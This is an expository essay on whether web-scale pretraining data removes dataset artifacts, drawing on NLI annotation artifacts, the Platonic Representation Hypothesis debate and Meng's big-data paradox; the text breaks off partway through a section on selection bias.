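# Whether web-scale pretraining data removes dataset artifacts

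## Dataset artifacts and the question of scale

A dataset artifact is a regularity that comes from how people collected, wrote, labelled or filtered the data rather than from the things the data describe. Machine-learning models learn whatever regularities help them on their training data, including artifacts. A model that relies on an artifact can score well on a benchmark and fail elsewhere. Many of the best-documented artifacts are in datasets that researchers built for a single task. Developers now train large general models on text and images from across the web, and it is an open question whether artifacts fade as training data approach a broad sample of what people publish, or whether web data has artifacts of its own.

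Natural language inference (NLI) is a standard example. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for two widely used NLI datasets, SNLI, with about 550,000 sentence pairs, and its more varied successor MNLI, with about 425,000. Workers read a premise, which for SNLI was a Flickr photo caption, and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true given the premise, one possibly true and one definitely false. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

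Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MNLI test sets, where that baseline gives about 35%. The label describes a relation between the premise and the hypothesis, so a classifier that never sees the premise should do little better than this baseline. In parallel, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, obtained 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI with a neural network, and beat the baseline on six of the ten NLI datasets they examined.

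Single words account for much of this. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in SNLI hypotheses, all in contradictions. Contradictions also contained 84% of the occurrences of "no" and 88% of those of "sleeping". A worker who needs a false sentence quickly can negate something in the caption or say that the people in it are sleeping. The instructions probably contributed too. Their sample premise described two dogs running through a field, and the sample entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors". The words "animal" and "outdoors" are among those most typical of entailment in SNLI.

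A model takes a shortcut when it relies on such a cue, which works on the training data but fails where the cue no longer predicts the right answer. To find out whether full NLI models, which do receive the premise, take shortcuts, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had mislabelled. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Hard pairs may also be difficult for other reasons, so the gap of about 20 points is not an exact measure of shortcut use, but it is hard to explain without shortcuts. The hard subset is also a small case of distribution shift, a difference between training and test data. The same workers wrote the sentences, but the words in them no longer predict the label as they usually do.

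Deleting the offending examples is a limited remedy because it can create new artifacts. If one removes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue for those labels instead.

### Real patterns

The negation cue supports correct predictions on sentences the classifier has never encountered, so it is not noise. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), a philosophical defence of moderate realism about beliefs, helps to explain what it is. The paper begins with a simpler case, grids of 900 dots in which runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, with varying amounts of random noise. Transmitting a grid by listing the colour of each dot takes 900 bits. A message that states the rule and then lists the exceptions is far shorter when there is little noise, but with enough noise it is no shorter. On Dennett's criterion,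 a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

The negation cue passes this test for SNLI. Suppose someone wants to send the SNLI labels to a person who already has the sentences. The three labels are equally common, so each takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits, and the labels of the 52 "Nobody" cases take about 82 bits. The rule "Nobody means contradiction" takes about 17 bits, with 15 to pick one word from a vocabulary of about 30,000 and fewer than 2 to name the label. The rule therefore saves about 65 bits, and SNLI has many such words.

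The rule is useless for inference in general, because negative sentences often follow from other sentences, as "Nobody is in the room" follows from "The room is empty". One of the ten datasets in the survey by Poliak and colleagues, MPE, provides something close to a test of this. Like SNLI, it uses captions of Flickr photographs, but its hypotheses are simplified versions of existing captions, so no worker had to invent a contradiction. On MPE the hypothesis-only model did no better than always guessing the most common label. None of the ten words most closely tied to contradiction is a negation, and their scores range from 0.50 to 0.67, compared with 0.81 to 1.00 for the corresponding words in SNLI. MPE has only about 10,000 pairs, which gave the model less to learn from, but the word counts support the same conclusion as the accuracy.

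A dataset-real pattern is a regularity that helps to predict or compress a given dataset, whether or not it holds elsewhere. A world-real pattern still holds when the same subject matter is sampled in another way. The negation cue is dataset-real in SNLI but not world-real for inference. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) draws nearly the same distinction. It treats compression as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, and adds that the regularities must persist across datasets generated from the same target. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) describes model training as a search for real patterns in Dennett's sense. If that is right, the search finds dataset-real patterns in the first place, because the training procedure has only the dataset to work on.

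### Artifacts relative to a task

The link between negation and contradiction is a fact about how people write contradictions on request, and a psychologist studying that behaviour would call it a finding. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that neither economy of description nor projectability (whether a pattern extends to further cases) can separate patterns that reflect structures in the world from patterns that do not, and concludes that all patterns have an equally strong claim to reflect such structures. The negation cue fits this conclusion rather well, since it is caused by the habits of crowd workers, which are part of the world. It becomes an artifact only when someone wants to use the data to learn about inference. "World-real" is therefore always short for "real with respect to this subject matter".

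A stricter view would remove much of this dependence on purpose. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, hold that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, because meaning depends on how words combine. They call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any single feature of the input. By this standard, even the correlation between "amazing" and a positive film review is spurious. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built only to sort reviews may benefit from it, but a competent reader knows that the word can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence and does not decide on the word alone.

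Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that this puts very different correlations in one class. Suppose that reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation for "pizza" would vanish among reviewers who dislike pizza, but the one for "amazing" would break only if the word changed its meaning. He also uses a small artificial grammar to show that words are uninformative about the label only when several probabilities balance exactly, which almost never happens in real text. Researchers therefore need knowledge of the subject to decide which correlations are a threat. His position is more usable for large corpora, since a standard that almost all natural text fails cannot separate better data from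 worse. Negation is still hard to classify, because deleting "not" from a hypothesis often changes the correct label, yet the word's overall correlation with contradiction in SNLI comes from how the workers wrote their hypotheses.

The strict view did yield a result that bears directly on scale. Gardner and colleagues model human bias as selective rejection. A person draws examples from an unbiased pool with two equally likely labels, and whenever a certain word appears with the "wrong" label, discards the example with probability r and draws again. Among the examples that contain the word, the favoured label then has a share of

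1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0 this is one half, and with r = 0.1 it is 52.6%. The formula does not include the number of examples, so more data from the same biased procedure does not change the artifact's size and only makes it easier to detect. With 100 occurrences of the word, a deviation of 2.6 percentage points is about half a standard error, and with 10,000 it is more than five.

The derivation assumes that one procedure is repeated, but a web corpus grows largely by adding new procedures. Shop pages, forum threads, manuals and newspapers come from different writers with different purposes, and the formula doesn't establish whether their biases cancel. SNLI and MNLI offer an early, ambiguous hint. MNLI took its premises from several genres, including fiction, letters and telephone speech, but crowd workers still wrote the hypotheses to order, as they had for SNLI. Hypothesis-only accuracy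 fell from 69% on SNLI to about 55% on MNLI, which is still 20 points above the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

### How web-scale training works

A web corpus begins with a crawl, in which a program downloads a page, collects its links, follows them and repeats the process across a very large number of pages. Developers then strip out menus and advertisements and discard spam, pages in unwanted languages and text that a set of rules or a trained classifier rates as poor. They also remove duplicates, because the same licence, news story or product description can appear on thousands of sites. For images, they typically keep each picture together with the text that the page's author attached to it. Curation is the general term for selecting, filtering and rebalancing data before training, and every step involves a choice that can leave a regularity in the data.

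Pretraining means training a general model on such a corpus before anyone has chosen its task. For a language model, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters so that the token that actually follows becomes more probable. Training minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With logarithms to base 2, this is the number of bits per token needed to encode the text using the model. The connection with Dennett is therefore more than an analogy, because a language model becomes a better compressor of its corpus as it trains. Regularities in how people make web pages can shorten the code just as facts about the world can.

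CLIP, a type of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from captioned images. It has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. For each training batch of N images and their N captions, the software computes how similar every image's numbers are to every caption's. It then adjusts both networks to raise the similarity scores of the true pairs relative to all the others. Anything in an image that helps distinguish its caption from the rest of the batch lowers the training error, whether it is the object in the foreground, the background or a watermark.

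People commonly use a pretrained model in two ways. Zero-shot testing applies the model to a task without training it on examples from that task. With CLIP, the user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and assigns an image to the category whose caption scores highest. With a language model, the user describes the task in words. Fine-tuning continues training on another dataset, usually much smaller and made for one purpose.

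### Three separate questions

To find out whether the web corpus has artifacts of its own, one has to compare it with data on the same subject matter that was sampled differently. This could be another web corpus that other people crawled and filtered, or records of how often things occur outside the web.

Even if a web corpus were nearly free of artifacts, a model pretrained on it could still learn the negation cue when fine-tuned on SNLI. The hypothesis-only network of Poliak and colleagues started from word representations trained on 840 billion tokens of web text and still learned the give-away words, although word representations are much less than a fully pretrained model. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested a fully pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on fact verification, where a system must say whether evidence supports a claim,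 refutes it or is insufficient. In zero-shot tests, the model recognised insufficient evidence well, even when the evidence was on the right topic. After fine-tuning on examples in which a fixed placeholder stood in for the missing evidence, it lost that ability in all five training runs. Fine-tuning on insufficient-evidence examples constructed in several ways avoided most of the damage.

Whether a web-trained model exploits artifacts in a benchmark it never trained on is a separate question, because the model has had no labelled examples from which to learn the cue, unless the crawl included the benchmark. Benchmarks do still contain such cues. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined TruthfulQA, which tests whether language models repeat common falsehoods, in a version that pairs each of 790 questions with one correct and one incorrect answer. A classifier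 using six surface features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negations, picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy without access to the questions, where guessing gives 50%. However, the classifier learned from labelled answers in the benchmark, which a language model in a zero-shot test does not have. Such a model could only have learned the cue from the web, which is conceivable because the questions concern popular misconceptions, and a negative answer to these is often correct.

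## The case that broad data removes artifacts

According to the view that broad data removes artifacts, each artifact belongs to one way of collecting data, while facts about the world affect every source. A model trained on enough pooled sources should therefore learn little except the facts. For example, there is no particular reason to expect SNLI's link between negation and contradiction in a newspaper or a repair manual, but the fact that a sleeping dog is not running constrains what people write almost everywhere. Practical results also support this view, such as CLIP's unusual accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images.

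### The dilution argument

Suppose that a task has two equally common labels. In one source a cue agrees with the label 90% of the time, and in all other sources it agrees 50% of the time, which is chance. If the tilted source makes up a share w of the pool, the cue agrees with the label in a proportion

0.5 + 0.4w

of all examples. The cue's value to a model is the amount by which it lowers the log loss, the average of −log p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A model that ignores the cue and knows nothing else gives each label a probability of one half and loses ln 2, or 0.693 nats per example. When w = 1, a model that uses the cue loses 0.325 nats, so it saves about 0.37. When agreement exceeds one half by only a small amount ε, the saving is about 2ε², which here equals 0.32w². It therefore shrinks with the square of the source's share.

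| Share of the pool (w) | Agreement of cue and label | Saving in nats, sources indistinguishable | Saving in nats, source recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 0.0032 | 0.037 |
| 0.01 | 50.4% | 0.00003 | 0.0037 |

At w = 0.01 the cue is still easy to detect in a large corpus, but using it would move a well-calibrated model's probability only from 50% to 50.4%, which seldom changes an answer. A model of limited size also gains more from using its parameters to learn other patterns. This weakening of the cue is the strongest point in favour of broad data, because it happens even if nobody knows the artifact exists.

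One of the two conditions the argument needs is that the sources do not share a tilt. If the cue agreed with the label 55% of the time in all the other sources, pooled agreement could never fall below 55%, and the saving could never fall below 0.005 nats, which is about 150 times the fully diluted value. Opposite tilts can cancel, but nothing guarantees that they will. For example, most photographers put their subject near the centre of the picture, so adding pictures from more photographers would not remove that tilt.

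The other condition is that the model cannot recognise the source. A model that can may apply the cue only where it works. For a source that makes up 1% of the pool, the cue then saves 0.01 × 0.37 = 0.0037 nats per example, over a hundred times more than the diluted cue. This advantage grows as the source shrinks. In a pool of 100 equal sources, each with its own 90% cue, a model that could not tell the sources apart would save roughly 0.003 nats per example from all the cues together. A model that recognised every source would save the full 0.37, the same as if the sources had never been pooled. Recognition is a realistic worry, since classifiers can often tell which dataset an image came from. It does no harm as long as the model applies each cue only where it holds, but it can cause errors when a new input resembles a familiar source and the cue no longer predicts the answer.

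Pooling data can even create an artifact. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that adding images from a second hospital often made a medical model worse, even when the addition brought the training data closer to the test data. They attribute this to marks specific to each hospital's images. Within one hospital, these marks are the same for sick and healthy patients, so they predict nothing. When the pool combines hospitals with different disease rates, the marks predict disease because they reveal which hospital an image came from. Balancing the combined dataset removed the problem in some cases but not all.

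### Facts that many sources record

The dilution argument assumes that facts recur across sources. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth (2021) put forward in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* as part of research on AI alignment, gives a reason to expect this. Most details of a physical system don't affect anything far away. Someone across the room from a balloon needs to know only its size, colour and temperature, not the exact positions of its molecules. According to the hypothesis, such short summaries are the concepts that people ordinarily use, and a wide range of learning systems will arrive at much the same ones. In a set of slides, Wentworth adds that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work as it does, since nobody could repeat an experiment if every distant detail mattered.

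*Natural Abstractions* separates this claim from the Redundant Information Hypothesis, a mathematical account of what natural abstractions are. Under that hypothesis, many separate parts of the world carry the same information, so an observer who loses any one of them can recover the information from the rest. Wentworth's argument concerns the physical world, but it extends easily to a web corpus. Maps, holiday photographs, novels and boat timetables all show that Venice has canals, so a crawl that missed one of these sources would still contain the fact. SNLI's link between negation and contradiction is particular to that dataset, so a crawl that missed SNLI would lose it.

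However, redundancy only shows which patterns are widespread. Thousands of shops photograph kettles against a white background, so web data records the background nearly as well as the handle. Similarly, a popular misconception may appear on more pages than its correction. Redundancy cannot distinguish these shared biases from facts without data about the world collected by some means other than the web.

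The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* raises a more basic objection. It argues that when different systems converge on the same abstractions, they do so almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. This is a serious alternative explanation for web-trained models, because developers use similar architectures and overlapping crawls. Evidence for the hypothesis should therefore come from models that differ as much as possible. The best-known attempt to provide such evidence compares image models with text models.

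### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, claim that neural networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, training data are the shadows, and the models supposedly recover the reality behind them.

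Huh and colleagues' main test uses 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A model represents each input as a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how similarly the model represents the two inputs. For each image, they found the ten nearest other images according to a vision model and the ten captions nearest to that image's caption according to a language model. They then counted how many of those ten captions belonged to the ten images. The average count, divided by ten, is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. The score rose steadily as the language models got better at predicting text. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks also had more similar representations.

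The highest score in the comparison of vision and language models was 0.16. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01 and identical ones 1, so even the best pairs of models agreed on fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a major difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why different neural networks should converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions. The first reason includes the claim that matters most for artifacts, which is that as data grow, a model that reduces its average error on the dataset also reduces its average error on reality. This follows if the dataset is a random sample of reality. But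 a web crawl is a sample of what people chose to publish, so more of it brings a model closer to the published record, which may not resemble the world in the respects that matter.

They also prove a result for an idealised world, which consists of a sequence of discrete events. Every kind of observation, such as a picture or a sentence, is a deterministic one-to-one function of the event. A contrastive model learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Up to a constant, the similarity it learns for observations a and b is their pointwise mutual information,

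log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

which is high when a and b occur together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. One-to-one observation leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so a model of pictures and a model of sentences end up with the same similarities, and both match those of the underlying events. Huh and colleagues support the idea with a study of colour, in which co-occurrence in images and co-occurrence in text both gave roughly the layout of colours that people perceive. The colours of particular objects, which writers often leave unstated, are a harder case.

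The proof assumes a world in which nobody decides which events to photograph or write about, so it leaves out the collection procedure, which is where artifacts come from. If photographers and writers both skipped the same events, the two models could still match each other, but both would be wrong about how often those events occur.

Huh and colleagues concede much of this. A picture cannot convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they suggest that when two kinds of data carry different information, the information they share limits how far alignment can rise. They expect scale to reduce false statements by language models only if future training data are sufficiently diverse and lossless. They also predict that larger models will exaggerate the biases in their data less and reflect them more accurately. If so, the model will still learn any artifacts that remain after datasets are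 pooled.

### How closely the models agree

Several papers in 2026 disputed the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations have no real similarity. Representations with more dimensions look more alike by chance, and studies usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances to score well. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the pairing of images and captions, recomputed the score, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between language skill and centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that compares all the distances at once, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour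 score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models' representations are becoming more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in their overall arrangement.

Shared neighbours may be weaker evidence of alignment between models than they seem. In a set of 1,024 captioned images, a picture of a car may have only one other car to match, so both models choose it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set to 15 million, where a vision model can find a car in the same pose and a language model can find a caption about the same make. The ten-neighbour score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score remained stable when they let the neighbourhood grow with the set, to 1% of all items, which indicates agreement on broad categories. They also found that recent language models no longer become more aligned with vision as they improve on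 tests of reasoning and knowledge.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply to both criticisms in *From Plato to Aristotle*. The first reply is that an item's ten nearest neighbours get closer to it as a dataset grows, so a fall in the score is at least partly a change of scale. This is right, but the change of scale is the same for two vision models or two language models, and Koepke and colleagues found that such pairs still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets. The second reply is harder to dismiss. Shi and colleagues show that shuffling can remove a real trend in CKA when the score is a maximum over layers, because the level expected by chance also varies between models. The trend kept its direction at fixed layers, so they regard overall convergence as an open question.

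Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace the apparent levelling-off to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between knowledge-test scores and alignment with a vision model was 0.46 on short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on careful human descriptions. The correlation was still 0.59 after they shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length alone does not explain the difference. Alignment between vision and language reached just over 0.3 on the better captions, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same kind.

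Some evidence also concerns how models use their representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) identifies, for each word, the direction in a model's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps one model's directions onto another's. Adding a rotated direction from a text-only model to one region of an image changed the object that a vision–language model named there. However, the vision–language model also learned from text, so the two models differ less than a pure vision model and a pure language model would.

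All sides now accept that models agree on broad categories, but this agreement is weak evidence about whether they rely on artifacts. A vision model can place pictures of cows near each other, and a language model can do the same with captions about cows, even if the vision model relies on grass to recognise a cow. The nearest-neighbour score can stay high despite this shortcut until someone tests the vision model on a cow at the beach.

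### Agreement with the world or with the same data

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* infers from the agreement between models that their representations agree with reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that convergence alone does not determine what a representation is about, since models could converge on a spurious correlation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of different kinds share structure, but rejects the claim that this structure reveals a fundamental reality. Testing whether models have converged on reality or on a spurious correlation requires cases in which the right answer is known independently.

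Language models can converge on wrong answers as well as right ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

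Models may make the same errors because they share training data, but some wrong options are also more tempting than others. Where the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on an answer that is marked as an error, which could explain part of why agreement on errors rises with accuracy. The test format can contribute too. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, though this pattern depended on a single small model.

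A study of forecasting provides weaker evidence than it appears to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions, and lists overlapping training data among the likely causes. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), which is the same for every model. If two forecasters chose probabilities independently and at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, on questions whose answer was "yes" half the time, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, even though they shared no source of information.

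Controlled training gives clearer evidence about causes. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small image and language models on datasets that shared a fixed proportion of examples. Greater overlap made the representations more similar in nearly every setting. They also kept the images constant and varied the task, for instance by training one model to label shape and the other to label digit, and found that similarity rose as the tasks became more alike. The results support both explanations, shared data and similar tasks. The experiment probably understates the effect of common origins, because two halves of a dataset come from the same collection procedure and contain the same artifacts even when they share no examples.

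Shared architecture is another possible cause of similarity between models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and only 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes the similarity that remains after training to common architecture and data statistics. However, Gröger and colleagues found that model size inflates CKA, so the comparison may reflect the measure as much as the models. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports a different result for vision models. Its 162 trained models had an average score of 0.196 for shared structure, compared with 0.031 for a control that involved no training. The trained models that shared more structure with the others also better predicted activity in a brain area involved in recognising objects, with a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.06 among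 untrained networks. Because brain recordings are not web data, this is among the better evidence that models share something beyond the quirks of a web crawl.

Human judgements of similarity also support this case. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) finds that the structure common to vision and language models follows fine distinctions that people make. This check is less independent, because people with the same habits of perception took the photographs and wrote the text. The same problem affects comparisons between image and text models in general. These models share few or no training examples, but if people tend to photograph and write about weddings more than dental appointments, both kinds of model will learn that emphasis. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which supports the Platonic hypothesis, finds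 common structure even between a model trained on the labelled image collection ImageNet and CLIP models trained on web data, but it describes the full separation of shared training data from shared world structure as an open question.

In an artificial world, researchers can separate the facts from the process that generates data about them, because they decide what the facts are. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) does this and finds that models each trained on several tasks develop aligned representations, even when the models have no task in common. This convergence did not guarantee that later learning went well. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on new entities, certain tasks caused the models to store those entities apart from the representation of the world they had already learned.

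## The case that the web is one more biased dataset

According to the opposing view, a larger web corpus does not close the gap between what people publish and what the world is like. One cause is reporting bias, the difference between how often things happen and how often people mention them. Crawlers' limited reach and developers' filters add to the gap. Collecting ten times as many pages under the same rules only gives developers a more precise estimate of what people post and filters let through.

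In an exercise that computer-vision researchers call "Name That Dataset", a classifier guesses which dataset a picture came from. It could not do better than chance if every dataset were a random sample of the same visual world. Most people on both sides accept that web data are biased, but they disagree about how much of the bias remains as the data grow. A result from survey statistics makes that question precise.

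### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, set out to compare small surveys with huge datasets that nobody sampled at random. Take a population in which each person has a value, such as 1 for those who plan to vote for a certain candidate and 0 for everyone else. If a dataset contains a fraction f of the population, then

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

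The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the value across the population and measures how hard the problem is. If everyone had the same value, data from one person would be enough. The middle term depends on data quantity and falls to zero when the dataset contains everyone. The first term, ρ, measures data quality. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's value and an indicator that is 1 if the dataset contains that person and 0 otherwise. Meng calls it the data defect correlation.

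The identity follows from the fact that the error of the sample mean equals the covariance between the indicator and the value, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. The indicator's standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing that by f gives the middle term. The identity holds exactly for any way of collecting data, as long as the values in the dataset are correct.

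Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 0.00007 for the roughly 230 million people who could vote in the United States in 2016. It can be much larger when people decide for themselves whether to respond. From a large survey about that year's presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's voters. Suppose that 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, state their preference, and that true support for a candidate is 50%. With a ρ of −0.005, the error is −0.005 × √99 × 0.5, so the data understate support by 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of about 400 people would have a standard error of the same size. An analyst who treated the 2.3 million responses as a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.07 points, but the estimate would be wrong by about 76 standard errors. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because more data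 can make analysts more confident in a wrong answer.

A correlation of 0.005 seems negligible, as does the difference in response rates that would produce it here: 0.95% for the candidate's supporters and 1.05% for everyone else.

More data help if ρ stays constant as the dataset grows. But an analyst who collects more data in the same way keeps the ratio between the two response rates constant instead, and ρ then rises.

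| Share of the population in the dataset | Error if ρ stays constant (points) | Equivalent random sample | Error if the ratio of response rates stays constant (points) | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 400 | 2.5 | 400 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 4,400 | 2.5 | 400 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 40,000 | 2.5 | 400 |
| 95% | 0.06 | 760,000 | 2.5 | 400 |

If the ratio is constant, the error begins to shrink only once the dataset contains every non-supporter, which happens at about 95% of the population. This agrees with Gardner and colleagues' formula for selective rejection, which does not include the number of examples. Nobody knows what fraction of the population a web corpus contains, or even which population to use, but no crawl contains 95% of what people see, say and do.

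The dataset also gives no warning. The indicator is 1 for everyone in it, so an analyst cannot estimate ρ without information from outside.

### The vaccine surveys

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with official counts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. In May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points (14 to 20, allowing for a 5% inaccuracy in the CDC's figures). A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks overestimated it by 14 points (11 to 17 with the same allowance). An Ipsos poll for the news site Axios, which surveyed about 1,000 people at a time, was about 4 points too high. For estimating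 national uptake in April, the Facebook survey's weekly sample was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to members who lacked them. In one wave, 21 respondents, about 1% of the sample, came from this group. Without them, the estimate would have been half a point higher and further from the truth. A web crawl would also tend to miss such people.

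Small surveys are not always accurate either. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the CDC's figure. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found that in India, the Facebook survey, with about 25,000 responses a week, was wrong by 37 points on average and typically only as accurate as 2 random responses. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people, designed as a probability sample, was still wrong by 14 points and typically only as accurate as 9.

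Pooling data from different sources may not cancel their biases. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. Of the 29 surveys with a statistically significant error, 24 overestimated the rate, so an analyst who pooled all 34 would probably still have overestimated it. However, seven of the eight earliest surveys underestimated the rate.

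In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Reinhart and Tibshirani, who designed the Facebook survey, replied to an early version of the American study. They agreed that their survey overestimated vaccination, but they had built it to detect changes and compare places, and a constant bias does little harm to either. A random sample of 10 people could not rank the 50 states at all, and they calculated that ranking the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did would take a random sample of nearly 4,000 people in late March 2021 and between 15,000 and 20,000 by the summer.

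Bradley and colleagues object that the bias grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the Facebook survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Yet their figures support part of the defence. The rank correlation between the survey's ordering of the states and the CDC's rose from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May, even as the survey's national estimate got worse. Yang and colleagues also found that the effective sample size increased when they estimated changes over time, or differences between men and women, instead of overall rates. A biased dataset can therefore be valuable for some questions even when it is nearly useless for others.

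### From averages to trained models

Meng confines his result to averages and calls individual predictions a harder problem. Part of the result still applies to predictions, because the value in the identity can be any number attached to an example, including a model's loss on it. For a fixed model, the identity then gives the difference between the average loss on a web corpus and the average loss on the population the developers care about. Models tend to do worse on kinds of input that the corpus seldom contains. This makes ρ negative, so the loss on web data understates the loss on that population. A larger test set from the same crawl narrows the margin of error but doesn't remove this bias. This is a problem for the claim by Huh and colleagues that lower average error on a growing dataset brings lower average error on reality.

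*The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) applies Meng's result to adding training data and concludes that more data cannot compensate for biased sampling. It describes the error as growing with the square root of the population, but for a given ρ, this is true only of the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size. The error itself need not grow. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), which concerns passively collected data about social systems, likewise finds that adding data is a very inefficient way to fix sampling problems.

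However, a trained model does more than estimate one average. It can give a different answer for every input, so a corpus with the wrong mixture of inputs may still teach it the right answers. Let s(x, y) be the probability that an example with input x and label y enters the corpus. By Bayes' rule, for any two labels A and B,

odds of A against B in the corpus = odds in the population × s(x, A)/s(x, B).

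### Selection on the input and selection on the label

If selection depends only on the input, the ratio is 1 and the corpus has the right odds. Suppose a birdwatcher uploads sharp photographs and deletes most blurred ones, whatever the species. The collection overstates how often photographs come out sharp, but the selection doesn't change which species a given photograph is likely to show. A flexible model can learn to name the birds, and more pictures will help. It will take longer to learn to name birds in blurred photographs, and if the birdwatcher deletes all of those, the collection has no examples of how to label them.

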